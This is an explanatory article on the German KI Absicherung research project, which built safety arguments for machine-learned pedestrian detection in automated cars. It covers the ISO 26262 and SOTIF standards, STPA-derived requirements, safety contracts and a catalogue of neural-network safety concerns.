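# KI Absicherung and its sister projects: building a safety argument for machine-learned pedestrian detection

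## The German research projects and the safety standards behind them

KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance") was a German research project that ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. Carmakers, suppliers, software firms and research institutes studied how a manufacturer could show that machine-learned software in an automated car is safe enough to use, taking pedestrian detection as their test case. To do this, they developed pedestrian detectors, artificial street scenes for training and testing, methods for finding and reducing errors, and a written argument to connect the results.

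A self-driving car in a city must detect pedestrians before it can brake or swerve for them. The car industry built its first prototypes for this task in the 1990s, according to *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), the supplier Valeo's final report on the project. The early systems searched camera images for hand-designed patterns of edges, a technique called HOG (histograms of oriented gradients). They gave acceptable results and went into series production. Deep neural networks were then much more accurate, and developers switched to them.

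A deep neural network is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers. Each layer transforms its input and passes the result on, and the output of the last layer is the prediction. For a camera image x, the network estimates the probability p(y | x) of a possible answer y, for instance that a certain rectangle in the image contains a pedestrian. Developers collect images xᵢ with the correct answers yᵢ, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers until −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is small, which means the network gives the correct answers a high probability.

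Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that no specification could cover pedestrians in all their variety well enough for a rule-based program to recognise every one. This is why developers use a neural network, but it also makes safety engineers uneasy. The network learns correlations between pixels and the boxes that people have drawn around pedestrians, without any concept of a person, and engineers have no full specification to check it against.

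Nagel gives two reasons why testing is not enough to show that a pedestrian detector is safe. First, a good detection rate leaves open what should happen with the pedestrians the detector misses, say 2 percent of them. Second, proving the system by driving alone would take an estimated 240 million test kilometres, all to be driven and evaluated again after every change to the system. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an article from the time of the project, gives a detection rate of over 99 percent as an example of the usual safety expectations, which the networks of the day did not meet. Feifel's dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), defended three and a half years after the project ended, still calls camera-based pedestrian detection a challenging milestone for automated driving.

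### Partners, money and structure

Volkswagen led the consortium. Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for data analysis and machine learning near Bonn, was its deputy and coordinated the science. The German economics ministry paid 19.2 million euros of the 41 million euro budget, and the partners paid the rest. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the announcement of the closing event in June 2022, lists 24 partners: four carmakers (Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Opel), five suppliers (including Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF), seven technology firms and eight research institutions.

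Other pages, such as Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance*, give the number as 28. That figure includes three outside technology firms (BIT Technology Solutions, neurocat and understand.ai) and the project office, EICT, which worked for the consortium but did not belong to the 24. Membership also changed after May 2020, when Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Absicherung* (2020) listed 25 partners. Three of those are missing from the closing list, which has two new ones.

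The partners divided the work into four technical subprojects and one for management. Gimm and Schicktanz (2022), in *KI Absicherung*, the final report of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describe each of them:

- Subproject 1 built the pedestrian detectors, as a realistic object of study.
- Subproject 2 produced synthetic images, that is, computer-rendered street scenes, together with exact data on what each scene contains.
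- Subproject 3 assembled a toolbox of methods for measuring and improving the safety of a network.
- Subproject 4 worked out the overall safety argument, including the test strategy.
- Subproject 5 ran the project and kept contact with standards bodies and certifiers.

*Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021), a talk by a Volkswagen engineer, shows five kinds of detector and who supplied them. Opel's network draws a flat (2D) box around each pedestrian in the image. BMW's places a 3D box in space, which also gives distance and extent. Intel contributed semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as "road" or "person", and ZF contributed instance segmentation, which also separates one person from the next. Heidelberg University's network estimates the body's pose in three dimensions, which later software can use to guess whether a person is about to step into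 the road. Valeo developed 3D box detection both from a single camera and from a camera combined with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) describes the use case as "single frame" detection from camera or LiDAR, meaning that the network processes each moment separately.

The partners trained and tested these networks mostly on rendered scenes. Real recordings are expensive because people have to label the pedestrians by hand, and European privacy law restricts filming in public places. Simulation is also preferable for dangerous scenes, such as a child running out in front of the car. Much of the project's evidence therefore concerns artificial pedestrians, and the consortium devoted a separate work package to whether it carries over to real streets.

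The plan listed 147 results for the four technical subprojects. Of these, 81 were documents, 31 were pieces of software and 11 were trained networks; the rest were synthetic data and computing infrastructure. That share of documents is about right for a project whose main product was a method. The schedule was tight. First versions of the detectors and a first definition of what the argument had to achieve were due after six months, and the rendering software after nine. A first derivation of requirements for the network from the safety goals was due only after 24 of the 36 months. The partners were therefore developing detectors, data, methods and argument largely in parallel, which Nagel names as one of the project's special difficulties.

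KI Absicherung was the first of four projects in what the German carmakers' association, the VDA, calls its "AI family". KI Delta Learning worked on adapting trained networks to new conditions without starting from scratch, KI Wissen worked on building existing knowledge such as traffic rules into networks, and KI Data Tooling worked on producing and managing training data. All four projects focused on learned components. KI Absicherung left validation of the whole chain, from the sensors to the brakes, to a separate VDA project called VV-Methoden.

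### ISO 26262: when something is broken

Car engineers already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization. It covers functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. A malfunction can come from a random hardware fault, such as a flipped bit in memory, or from a systematic error in the design of the hardware or software.

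Work under the standard starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list what could go wrong at the level of the vehicle and grade each hazard by severity (how badly people would be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (how well the driver or others could still prevent the harm). A table converts the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. For example, an automated car's failure to brake for someone on a crossing is rated D because it gets the worst grade on all three scales. The injury may be fatal, such situations come up constantly in city driving, and hardly anyone can step in when no driver is watching the road.

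The engineers then state a safety goal for the hazard and derive system, hardware and software requirements from it. These requirements inherit the level. For software, the standard lists properties that good code should have, such as never dividing by zero, and methods for ensuring them, with strictness depending on the level. It does not set a permitted failure rate for software.

This works for code that people have written but fits a trained network badly. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a seminar report, names source code review and exhaustive coverage testing as techniques from ISO 26262 that do not carry over directly. A reviewer who reads the program that runs a network learns almost nothing about whether it will detect a person in a wheelchair, because numbers learned in training determine the network's behaviour. The same report calls complete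 traceability the backbone of the evidence, meaning that every safety requirement should lead to the piece of software that implements it and to the tests for that piece. With a network, a requirement can be traced only to the network as a whole. Hüger reviewed the standards in 2021 and noted that ISO 26262 had nothing specific on machine learning, though its committee was discussing this for the third edition.

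### SOTIF: when nothing is broken

A more basic gap is that a network can miss a pedestrian even when there is no defective part or programming mistake for an engineer to find. Suppose a woman in a pale coat steps off the kerb while it is snowing. The camera works, the computer carries out every multiplication correctly, the program has no bug, and the network's weights are exactly those that training produced. The network still outputs no box for her, and the car drives on.

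Willers and colleagues place such misses outside ISO 26262 and under a newer standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The idea is that a function can be dangerous because it is not good enough, even when it runs exactly as built. The standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to functional insufficiencies. These may lie in the specification, if the developers never thought of a case, or in the performance of a component. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake.

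In these terms, the accident in the snow has a cause that engineers can work on. The functional insufficiency is the network's poor detection of pale figures on pale backgrounds, which was already present in July but caused no harm then. The snowfall is the triggering condition, which turns the insufficiency into a wrong output. The wrong output is a false negative (a pedestrian who is present but not reported), and the hazard is that the car does not brake.

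SOTIF work starts from the scenarios that a car may meet. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) sets out the four areas into which they fall:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | the developers know the scenario and the car copes | the developers know the scenario and the car may cause harm |
| **Unknown** | the car would cope, but nobody has looked | the car may cause harm and nobody has noticed |

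The aim is to shrink both unsafe areas. The developers use analysis and testing to find unsafe scenarios they did not know of, and they change the system to make the known ones safe. Once they know about the pale coat in the snow, they can add such scenes to the training data, use a LiDAR sensor to check the camera, or exclude snowfall from the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the places, weather, traffic and other conditions for which they design the function. They cannot list the scenarios that nobody has thought of, so they can only estimate the size of that area.

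SOTIF also calls for quantitative acceptance criteria. For each hazard, developers set a target, such as a maximum number of occurrences per hour of driving, and have to show that the car meets it. This suits networks better than a list of coding practices does, because networks are expected to make some errors and the safety argument is about how often and when. But SOTIF leaves the manufacturer to choose the target and to work out what it requires of a single component like the pedestrian detector.

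ISO published SOTIF in January 2019, half a year before the project began, as a preliminary specification titled *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. Nagel judged it sufficient only for driver assistance up to level 2 on the usual scale of automation, where the car steers and brakes but a human has to watch the road throughout, and found its analyses of limited use for learned functions. The full standard covered all levels of automation and added a clause on the period after customers start using the function, but it was still a framework, and it appeared only in June 2022, the month the project ended. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021), from another Fraunhofer institute, describes SOTIF as a high-level method that leaves both the process and the production of evidence open to interpretation. A team with a pedestrian detector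 therefore knew what it had to show but had little guidance on what evidence would be enough.

### The assurance case and its notation

The consortium set out to fill that gap with an assurance case, also called a safety case. An assurance case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, together with the evidence, context and assumptions on which the argument rests. ISO 26262 already calls for a safety case, so the method did not originate with machine learning. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) describes the structure of the argument. Safety goals lead to safety requirements, evidence shows that the system meets those requirements, and the argument as a whole has to take the operating conditions into account. According to the paper, a large part of the argument deals with how the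 developers have reduced the network's errors.

Such arguments get long, and weak steps are easy to overlook in running prose. Engineers therefore often draw them in goal structuring notation (GSN), a tree diagram. The top of the tree is a goal, which is a claim to be proved. Based on an example in Gimm and Schicktanz, the project's goal might be that the function detects every relevant pedestrian early enough for the car to brake or avoid them. The strategy below it describes how the engineers split up the claim, for instance by taking the known weaknesses of networks one at a time. This leads to smaller goals, such as "detection does not get unacceptably worse in rain", and each branch has to end in a piece of evidence, here perhaps a test report on rainy scenes. The context (urban intersections, in this project), the assumptions (the camera is clean and correctly mounted) and the justifications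 for particular steps appear to the side. The diagram makes a goal without evidence easy to spot, but no notation can show whether the evidence is strong enough to support the goal.

*An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, 2021) presents the project's overall approach as an assurance case that starts from the risks and rests on evidence. To describe the weaknesses of these perception functions, the paper draws on the "safety concerns" that Willers and colleagues had listed at Bosch. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) credit the safety-concerns concept with inspiring the later standard ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, though two of them had helped devise the concept.

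The project's leaders hoped for an industrial consensus on the method, with pedestrian detection as the demonstration, according to *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and colleagues, 2022). Gimm and Schicktanz report that the work package responsible for the safety argument began from the premise that a learned function is hard to defend as safe without further measures around it. Its members set out to show by example how to derive a safety argument from evidence, and they did not claim they could deliver a complete proof of safety for any actual pedestrian detector.

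## What the pedestrian detector must guarantee

An automated car must not run people over, but it is hard to say what this requires of software that receives camera images and returns bounding boxes. Neither the law nor public opinion specifies how early the car must detect a child behind a parked van, or whether someone on a skateboard counts as a pedestrian. Safety researchers call the difference between such incomplete expectations and a complete, consistent set of technical requirements the "semantic gap".

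In ordinary software, programmers have to close much of this gap themselves, because they cannot write code for a case without deciding what should happen in it. With a neural network, training examples replace most of those decisions. If the people who labelled the images drew no boxes around skateboarders, they made a safety decision, probably without noticing. It is also hard to say who is legally responsible for a failure if nobody wrote down what the detector had to do.

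In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) gives "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a superficial requirement. Engineers would have to define which characteristics make something a pedestrian. They would also have to specify from what distance the network must detect one, how much of the person other objects may hide, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Most of these answers depend on the car's speed, brakes and other sensors, so engineers can't get them from the network or its training data. The consortium therefore started with the accident and derived the detector's requirements from it.

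### From the accident to the requirement

The method for this was STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). STPA treats the car as a control system, whereas older safety analyses mostly start from a part that fails and follow the consequences. Engineers look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, and then for the ways the controller could come to issue them. According to *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), the main goal is to find such scenarios of inadequate control and derive safety constraints that eliminate or control them. STPA can find these scenarios even when no part is broken, so it suits the failures that SOTIF covers.

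In *Application of STPA for Safety Requirements of Machine Learning*, Acar Celik and colleagues (2022) drew on their experience in KI Absicherung to derive safety requirements for a pedestrian detector. They aimed to fill the gap that both standards leave between vehicle-level hazards and requirements on the network.

The safety analysis begins with the losses to prevent, which are death or serious injury and damage to the vehicle or other objects. The two resulting hazards are a collision with a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h in a city and a collision with the vehicle behind after unnecessary braking. The severity of the first hazard depends on speed, and the safety goal is to avoid that hazard.

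The engineers next draw a diagram of the control structure, which shows what each component sends to the others. In this car, a "pedestrian avoidance controller" operates the brake, relying on the perception system for information about the street. The engineers check each command against a fixed list of guide words: provided, not provided, too early or too late, stopped too soon or applied too long. For the brake, "not provided" yields the unsafe control action at the centre of the project's argument, in which the controller does not brake although a pedestrian is in the critical zone for the current speed. "Provided" yields the opposite error, unnecessary braking. The engineers then reverse each unsafe action to get a functional safety requirement, for instance that the controller shall brake whenever a pedestrian is in the critical zone.

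The last step is to explain how a working controller could fail to brake. STPA calls such an explanation a loss scenario. One standard cause is a wrong "process model", meaning the controller's internal picture of the thing it controls. Acar Celik and colleagues treat the network as part of that picture, so a missed pedestrian becomes wrong feedback to the controller. A loss scenario then has several causal factors: a weakness of the network, an underlying cause of that weakness (a "safety concern"), and a triggering condition. For each scenario the engineers write a machine learning safety requirement that would prevent it. Four of their examples, all with a pedestrian in the zone, are:

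| Triggering condition | Wrong output | Requirement on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| natural noise in the image | no box | detect pedestrians despite foreseeable disturbances, such as strong rain, dirt on the sensor or interference below high-voltage lines |
| naturally occurring adversarial patterns, which mislead the network | no box | detect pedestrians despite known adversarial attacks |
| strong occlusion | no box | detect partially occluded pedestrians |
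| inefficient computation | box arrives too late | process each frame in at most 40 ms, because the camera delivers 25 frames per second |

An auditor can trace each row up to a person's death and back down, and this traceability is the method's main benefit. But the rows vary in how well they work as test specifications. Only the last has a number, and it concerns an ordinary software property. The third row's scenario describes "strong" occlusion, but its requirement is to detect "partially" hidden people, which could mean a covered foot or a covered torso.

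### Which pedestrians count

No detector will find every person in the image, nor does it have to. Nagel reports that the partners held a workshop in Sankt Augustin on 2 and 3 December 2019 to agree on when a pedestrian counts as relevant. Acar Celik and colleagues use a "must-detect area", bounded by the camera's field of view and by a radius that depends on the braking distance, so the area grows with the car's speed.

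The following figures are an illustration and do not come from the project. Suppose that 0.5 seconds pass between a confirmed detection and the moment the brakes act, and that the car then slows by 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

s = v·t + v²/(2a).

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car covers 6.9 m during the delay and 12.1 m while braking, about 19 m in all. At 30 km/h, it needs about 8.5 m to stop. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the stopping distance at 50 km/h rises to 31 m, so the detector has to recognise pedestrians from farther away even if rain does not affect the image.

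If a pedestrian comes into view 30 m ahead of the car at 50 km/h, the car travels 11 m before it must start to react at 19 m. That takes 0.8 seconds, or 19 full frames at 25 frames per second. If the downstream software acts only after three detections in a row, "detect pedestrians" becomes something like this: on a dry road at up to 50 km/h, for every pedestrian who is in view from 30 m and less than half hidden, the detector shall output a correct box in three consecutive frames before the distance falls below 19 m. For any recorded or rendered sequence, a tester can check whether the detector meets this requirement. An average detection rate over all boxes would not show this, because a miss at 45 m lowers the average as much as a miss at 12 m.

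The zone in which the detector must find pedestrians needs a width as well as a distance ahead. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, point out that missing a pedestrian on the pavement may pose negligible risk, while missing one in the car's path may be catastrophic. But in the illustration the car takes about 2.2 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers over 3 m in that time. A person on the pavement could therefore walk into the car's path before it stops, so a zone that includes only the lane ahead would be too narrow.

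### The safety contract

The project wanted to state such requirements as safety contracts. A contract lists what a component guarantees, provided that certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. Project members published an example in 2022 for a detector that draws flat boxes around pedestrians, and called it "not necessarily complete":

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Input domain | all situations in a city in which pedestrians could be within range of the vehicle's sensors |
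| Assumptions | safety-relevant pedestrians are 50 to 250 cm in size and 3 to 50 m away |
| Guarantees | in each frame of a sequence, the box is within 20 cm of the true position; the network detects the pedestrian whenever other objects hide less than 50 percent of them; the confidence score for a successful classification is at least 70 percent |

The contract also depends on the rest of the car. The developers must know the quality of the camera signal or be able to determine it, and another component must compare the detector's boxes with radar and LiDAR data and check whether they make sense over time. If the detector finds a pedestrian in one frame, misses them in the next and finds them again in the third, this component can infer that the person was there throughout. The network's guarantees can be modest only because this component checks its output.

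Under this contract, the network guarantees nothing for some pedestrians. They include a child whose head alone is visible between two parked cars and, if "size" means height, someone lying in the road. The manufacturer still has to protect them, perhaps by making the car drive slowly past parked vehicles, and that duty belongs in another contract.

The 20 cm must also be converted to pixels before anyone can test the network against it. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels (again an illustration), 20 cm correspond to 40 pixels at 5 m and only 4 pixels at 50 m. Tolerances of this kind go back to earlier work. *The missing link* (2021) quotes a study that started from the rule that the car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. One requirement the study derived was to determine a pedestrian's position to within 50 cm.

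A real detector would need several contracts, because its safety goals conflict. It must miss few pedestrians to prevent collisions with them, and raise few false alarms to prevent collisions from behind. Lowering the threshold for reporting a pedestrian reduces misses but increases false alarms. Burton therefore describes assuring such systems as an optimisation problem, which developers approach in repeated cycles.

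Contracts also make a large argument manageable. One component's guarantee can serve as an assumption of the next. For example, the camera's guarantee about image quality supports the detector's assumption, and the detector's guarantee supports the next component's assumption. Nagel also describes using contracts within the argument itself. All the strategies and evidence that show one requirement to hold go into a package, and the higher-level argument relies only on the package's guarantee, not its details. A specialised team can then work on the package separately.

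The word "contract" caused some confusion because it was used for two related but different things, an interface between components and a wrapper around part of an argument. In the second half of 2021, after feedback on a milestone report, the team had to clarify what it meant by "safety contract". Progress had been slow before that too. In mid-2020 the overall argument was not far enough along to derive contracts from it, so the team first wrote a survey of contract-based design.

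### Atomic aspects

The team took most of the project to settle the requirements. When it began to look for metrics in the first half of 2020, its requirements were still missing or provisional. It borrowed a set from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, a 2020 paper by Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch and colleagues, and Gauerhof presented the work to the partners that June. By the end of the year the team was deriving its own requirements. According to Nagel, it aimed for clear and sufficiently detailed wording, concrete and checkable statements and figures, and no redundancy.

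The first version of the requirements needed revision. In the first half of 2021, the partners who developed the test methods commented on individual requirements, and Valeo added extensive remarks on whether anyone could verify them. The problems were unclear wording and repetition. For instance, a requirement on rain and a requirement on occlusion can both contain the same clause about the accuracy of the bounding box. If the network fails a test on occluded people in the rain, it is unclear which requirement it has violated. A team that later tightens the accuracy also has to find every copy of the clause.

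Valeo proposed to break the requirements into "atomic aspects", each stating a single safety aspect as concretely as possible. The requirement on foreseeable disturbances in the table above shows why this helps. It covers rain, dirt and electromagnetic interference in one sentence, and the word "foreseeable" leaves the list open. Acar Celik and colleagues themselves note that the requirement refers to no particular metric. As an illustration, it might be split into one aspect for rain up to a stated intensity, one for dirt covering up to a stated share of the lens, and one for the accuracy of the box, which the other two can refer to. The team discussed and refined its aspects, assigned metrics to them, and reconciled the metrics with the views of the method developers.

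The other teams received the final version in the second half of 2021, when at most a year of the project remained. It was still unclear how the requirements derived from accidents related to the known weaknesses of networks, which the method developers had been working on all along. In the project's last six months, Valeo explained that a loss scenario contains both, so fulfilling its requirement prevents the scenario and mitigates the weakness behind it. During the reworking, the team also found that the argument's separate levels for the "AI component" and the "AI algorithm" no longer made sense, and removed the latter. All this suggests that the chain from accident to requirement was less orderly in practice than on paper. The partners had to develop many of their tests before they had settled what the tests should show.

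### What "guarantee" can mean for a network

At the end of 2020, Nagel notes, the partners were still discussing what a guarantee could look like given the inherent uncertainty of learned functions. In its strict form a contract is a statement about every possible input. Burton writes it as

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

where I is the set of inputs, A the assumptions, G the guarantees and M(i) the system's output. In words, whenever an input fulfils the assumptions, the output fulfils the guarantees. A single missed pedestrian at 20 m in full view refutes the statement, and nobody can check all images of all streets. Burton concedes that no one will prove it in practice and replaces it with a threshold:

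P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC.

AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest tolerable probability that the system fulfils its guarantees. Engineers already accept such targets for hardware, so the word "guarantee" is still used, but in a weaker sense that refers to a rate.

The weaker form has two problems. The probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs in the operating domain, and Burton says nobody can ever fully characterise that distribution. The threshold also limits only how often the detector fails, not how the failures are distributed. A detector that meets a target of 99.9 percent could fail on one frame in a thousand at random, which the downstream checks would absorb, or on every frame that shows a person in a wheelchair. Burton therefore also allows for guarantees about the pattern of errors, such as a maximum number of consecutive errors or an equal spread across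 classes of input. For pedestrian detection, these guarantees matter at least as much as the overall error rate.

Shahbeigi and colleagues, including Burton, later tried to write the probability into the requirement. Their template has slots for the context, the metric, the limit, the number of consecutive inputs, the probability of failure and the confidence in the whole statement. They apply it to a network that detects lane markings on a US highway. The probability that the system leaves its safe area must be less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive that the error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames. They eventually derive that the network needs a recall above 0.910 (the share of real markings it finds) and a precision above 0.995 (the share of its detections that are real).

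The case study is presented as the first detailed one of its kind, and it goes further quantitatively than Acar Celik and colleagues did. But its numbers are less solid than they look, because the argument relies on engineering judgement when it moves from the car to the network. A model in which errors tend to persist from frame to frame gives a minimum accuracy of 0.973. The final requirement is only 0.889, because the researchers also count on other parts of the system and on validation results.

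Another approach is to prove something about the system around the network. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton link the accuracy of the bounding boxes to the safety goal and add a conservative correction step after the network's output. This step is ordinary software, so engineers can reason about it in the usual way. Checking their argument with a theorem prover revealed missing claims and mathematical concepts.

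*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) proposes "perception contracts", which take this idea further. Nautilus, a science magazine, explains them with an imprecise speedometer: a driver who knows that it is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit. Formally, the contract assigns to each state of the vehicle a set of outputs that the network might produce. The first part of the argument shows that the vehicle stays safe whichever output in the set occurs, and the second shows that the network's outputs stay within the set. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes an example in which the developers construct the sets from data and verify the first part by program analysis. This proof guarantees safety only while the network's outputs stay within the set, and whether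 they do so on an unfamiliar street must again be tested. A pedestrian who is missing from the output altogether is also harder to bound than a speedometer error.

Software can also calculate what a detector has to deliver. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a tool for reasoning with contracts, gives the example of a car approaching a crossing. The tool "divides" the contract for the whole system by the contracts for the controller to get minimum detection rates for the perception component. In the system contract, the probability of handling a pedestrian correctly must be at least 0.99·(1 − 0.1d) at distance d from the crossing, for d between 1 and 10. That is 89 percent at distance 1, about 50 percent at distance 5 and zero at distance 10. No manufacturer could put a car with such low targets on the road, but the example shows that deriving the detector's requirements from the system's need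 not depend on judgement once someone has modelled the controller and chosen the target.

A contract can guarantee something about a probabilistic component, provided that everyone who relies on the guarantee also accounts for the component's failure rate. This weakens the case for modular design, because a team that uses the detector's guarantee cannot entirely ignore how the detector works. Heavy rain, for example, may degrade the camera and the LiDAR at the same time, and the probability that both fail is then higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities.

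### Cars without a separate detector

All of this assumes that the car contains a pedestrian detector. In end-to-end driving, developers train one system as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Such a system may have no output that means "pedestrian, 18 m ahead", so a guarantee of 20 cm accuracy would have nothing to apply to. The objection is that the detector contract, however careful, will be irrelevant if such designs prevail.

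Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the upper half of the derivation still applies to a car driven by a single large network, because the unsafe control action concerns the brake and such a car can also fail to brake. *UniSTPA* (2025) applies STPA to an end-to-end system for motorway driving and extends the notion of an unsafe control action to the development process. Its examples include training that leaves the system poor at detecting small obstacles, and optimisation that favours fast cruising over safe merging. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, 2025) also drops the division by component. Its assurance case has three top-level parts, covering requirements, verification and validation, and the time after deployment, and a case study applies the framework to an end-to-end car. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers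 reusable arguments for vision-language-action models, which combine camera images and language to produce driving actions.

These proposals outline an argument, but they do not replace the checkable statement that the detector contract supplied. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey from August 2026, finds that most public papers on end-to-end driving systems report better benchmark results but offer no formal guarantees. It predicts that practical systems will need mechanisms that monitor or constrain the learned planner while the car drives.

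That expectation makes a detector necessary again. *UniSTPA* includes one monitor for the quality of perception and another for the planned trajectory. To reject a path that leads through a pedestrian, a monitor must be able to detect the pedestrian, and a contract like the one from 2022 could apply to that detection. Such a contract could also apply to end-to-end systems that still produce a map of surrounding objects as an intermediate result, although the guarantee is worth less if the planner can bypass the map. A monitor avoids that problem only if it is independent of the driving network, because a monitor that uses the network's internal features may miss the same pedestrian for the same reason.

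## Known weaknesses of neural networks as safety concerns

Before they train a pedestrian detector, engineers know many of the reasons why it may break its contract. For instance, the training images will not cover every kind of street, and nobody will be able to tell from the finished network why it missed a pedestrian. The partners in KI Absicherung called such problems "safety concerns" and used a list of them to organise their search for evidence.

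### From a gap in the data to a collision

The term "safety concerns" comes from Bosch, where Willers and colleagues defined them as "underlying issues which may negatively affect the safety of a system". Some directly cause a functional insufficiency, as when the training data lack winter scenes. Others, such as the opacity of the network, may not cause errors but make it hard to judge how safe the network is.

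This definition could cover almost anything, so it matters where a concern stands in relation to the terms of SOTIF. In the case of the woman in the pale coat, it comes at the start of the chain:

| Term | Meaning | The pedestrian in the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | an underlying problem with the network, its data or its metrics | hardly any training images show snow |
| Functional insufficiency | a weakness that the network has all the time | the network is poor at detecting pale figures on pale backgrounds |
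| Triggering condition | a circumstance that exposes the weakness | snow covers the street |
| Wrong output | a measurable error of the network | there is no box around the woman |
| Failure | wrong behaviour of the whole car | the car does not brake |
| Hazard | the event that the safety analysis set out to avoid | a collision with a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h |

*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* distinguishes a wrong output from a failure, because the first does not always lead to the second. If the network loses the woman for a single frame, the tracking software can fill the gap and the car still brakes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that has never seen a particular stop sign. It may mistake the sign for a different one that also requires the car to stop, and then nothing dangerous happens.

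Abrecht and colleagues argue against working backwards from a missing bounding box, because different triggering conditions can produce the same wrong output and need different remedies. If the network misses a pedestrian in snow, it may need more winter images, but if a pattern on a jacket misleads it, it may need training on such patterns. Safety concerns also carry over from one project to the next, whereas engineers usually have to adapt a remedy to each system.

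The work can still become very large. Schwalbe tells engineers to treat all possible combinations of concerns and triggering conditions. With twelve concerns and, say, fifty triggering conditions, that would be 600 cases, not counting combined conditions such as snow at dusk.

### Three papers from 2020

Hüger names three papers from 2020 as the basis of the project's list, and each classifies the weaknesses differently. Willers and colleagues list nine concerns, labelled SC-1 to SC-9, and ten approaches for mitigating them.

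In the *Strategy* paper, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger describe five "insufficiencies", sorted by where they become apparent. Lack of generalisation and lack of robustness concern the input: a network trained in European cities does worse in Asian ones, and squashed insects on the lens degrade its results. Lack of explainability concerns the inner workings, lack of plausibility the output, and lack of efficiency the computing time and memory. They divide the causes into "inherited" ones, which lie in the principles of current AI, and "acquired" ones, which arise during development, for instance from the choice of data. They accept the inherited causes as given and try to reduce the acquired ones.

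*Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, 2020) derives safety requirements from four insufficiencies of neural networks: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. The paper builds on a diagram of metrics that Nagel says Valeo and other partners developed over several months in 2019, until it filled about 16 pages. In the first half of 2020 they added a GSN structure and a modified list of insufficiencies, and the paper describes these extensions. "Incorrect internal logic" would fit an example the partners chose in spring 2020, in which the network might misclassify a pedestrian because of pixels outside the pedestrian's bounding box.

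The three papers thus had three names for much the same weakness: brittleness, lack of robustness and instability. Willers and colleagues classed it as a concern, while the other two papers classed it as an insufficiency. The distinction matters in a safety argument because a concern comes one step earlier in the causal chain, and a team that confuses the two may test for a symptom and believe it has dealt with the cause. The project adopted Bosch's term, "concern", and its definition almost word for word.

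### The project's list

In 2021, Hüger sorted the concerns into three groups, for data, network characteristics and metrics. Schwalbe's version from 2023 has twelve entries and a fourth group for everything else. All nine of the Bosch concerns are in it. The three additions match points in the *Strategy* paper, which has plausibility and efficiency among its insufficiencies and the specification of the ODD among the acquired causes. Most of the examples here are illustrations:

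| Group | Concern | Example | Bosch number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | poor labels | annotators draw no boxes around people behind the glass of a bus shelter, so the network learns to ignore them | SC-8 |
| Data | unrepresentative data | every camera used for recording had the same angle, but the cameras in production cars vary slightly | SC-1 |
| Data | inadequate specification of the ODD | the specification mentions rain but not the spray behind a lorry, so nobody collects such images | none |
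| Data | change over time | electric scooters come into use after the developers have collected their data | SC-2 |
| Data | unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | someone in a carnival costume crawls across the road | SC-4 |
| Data | poor separation of training and test data | neighbouring frames of one video are in both sets, so the test partly measures memory | SC-7 |
| Network | unreliable confidence | the network reports a lamp post as a person with 99 percent confidence | SC-5 |
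| Network | brittleness | a little sensor noise makes a box disappear, although a human sees the same scene | SC-6 |
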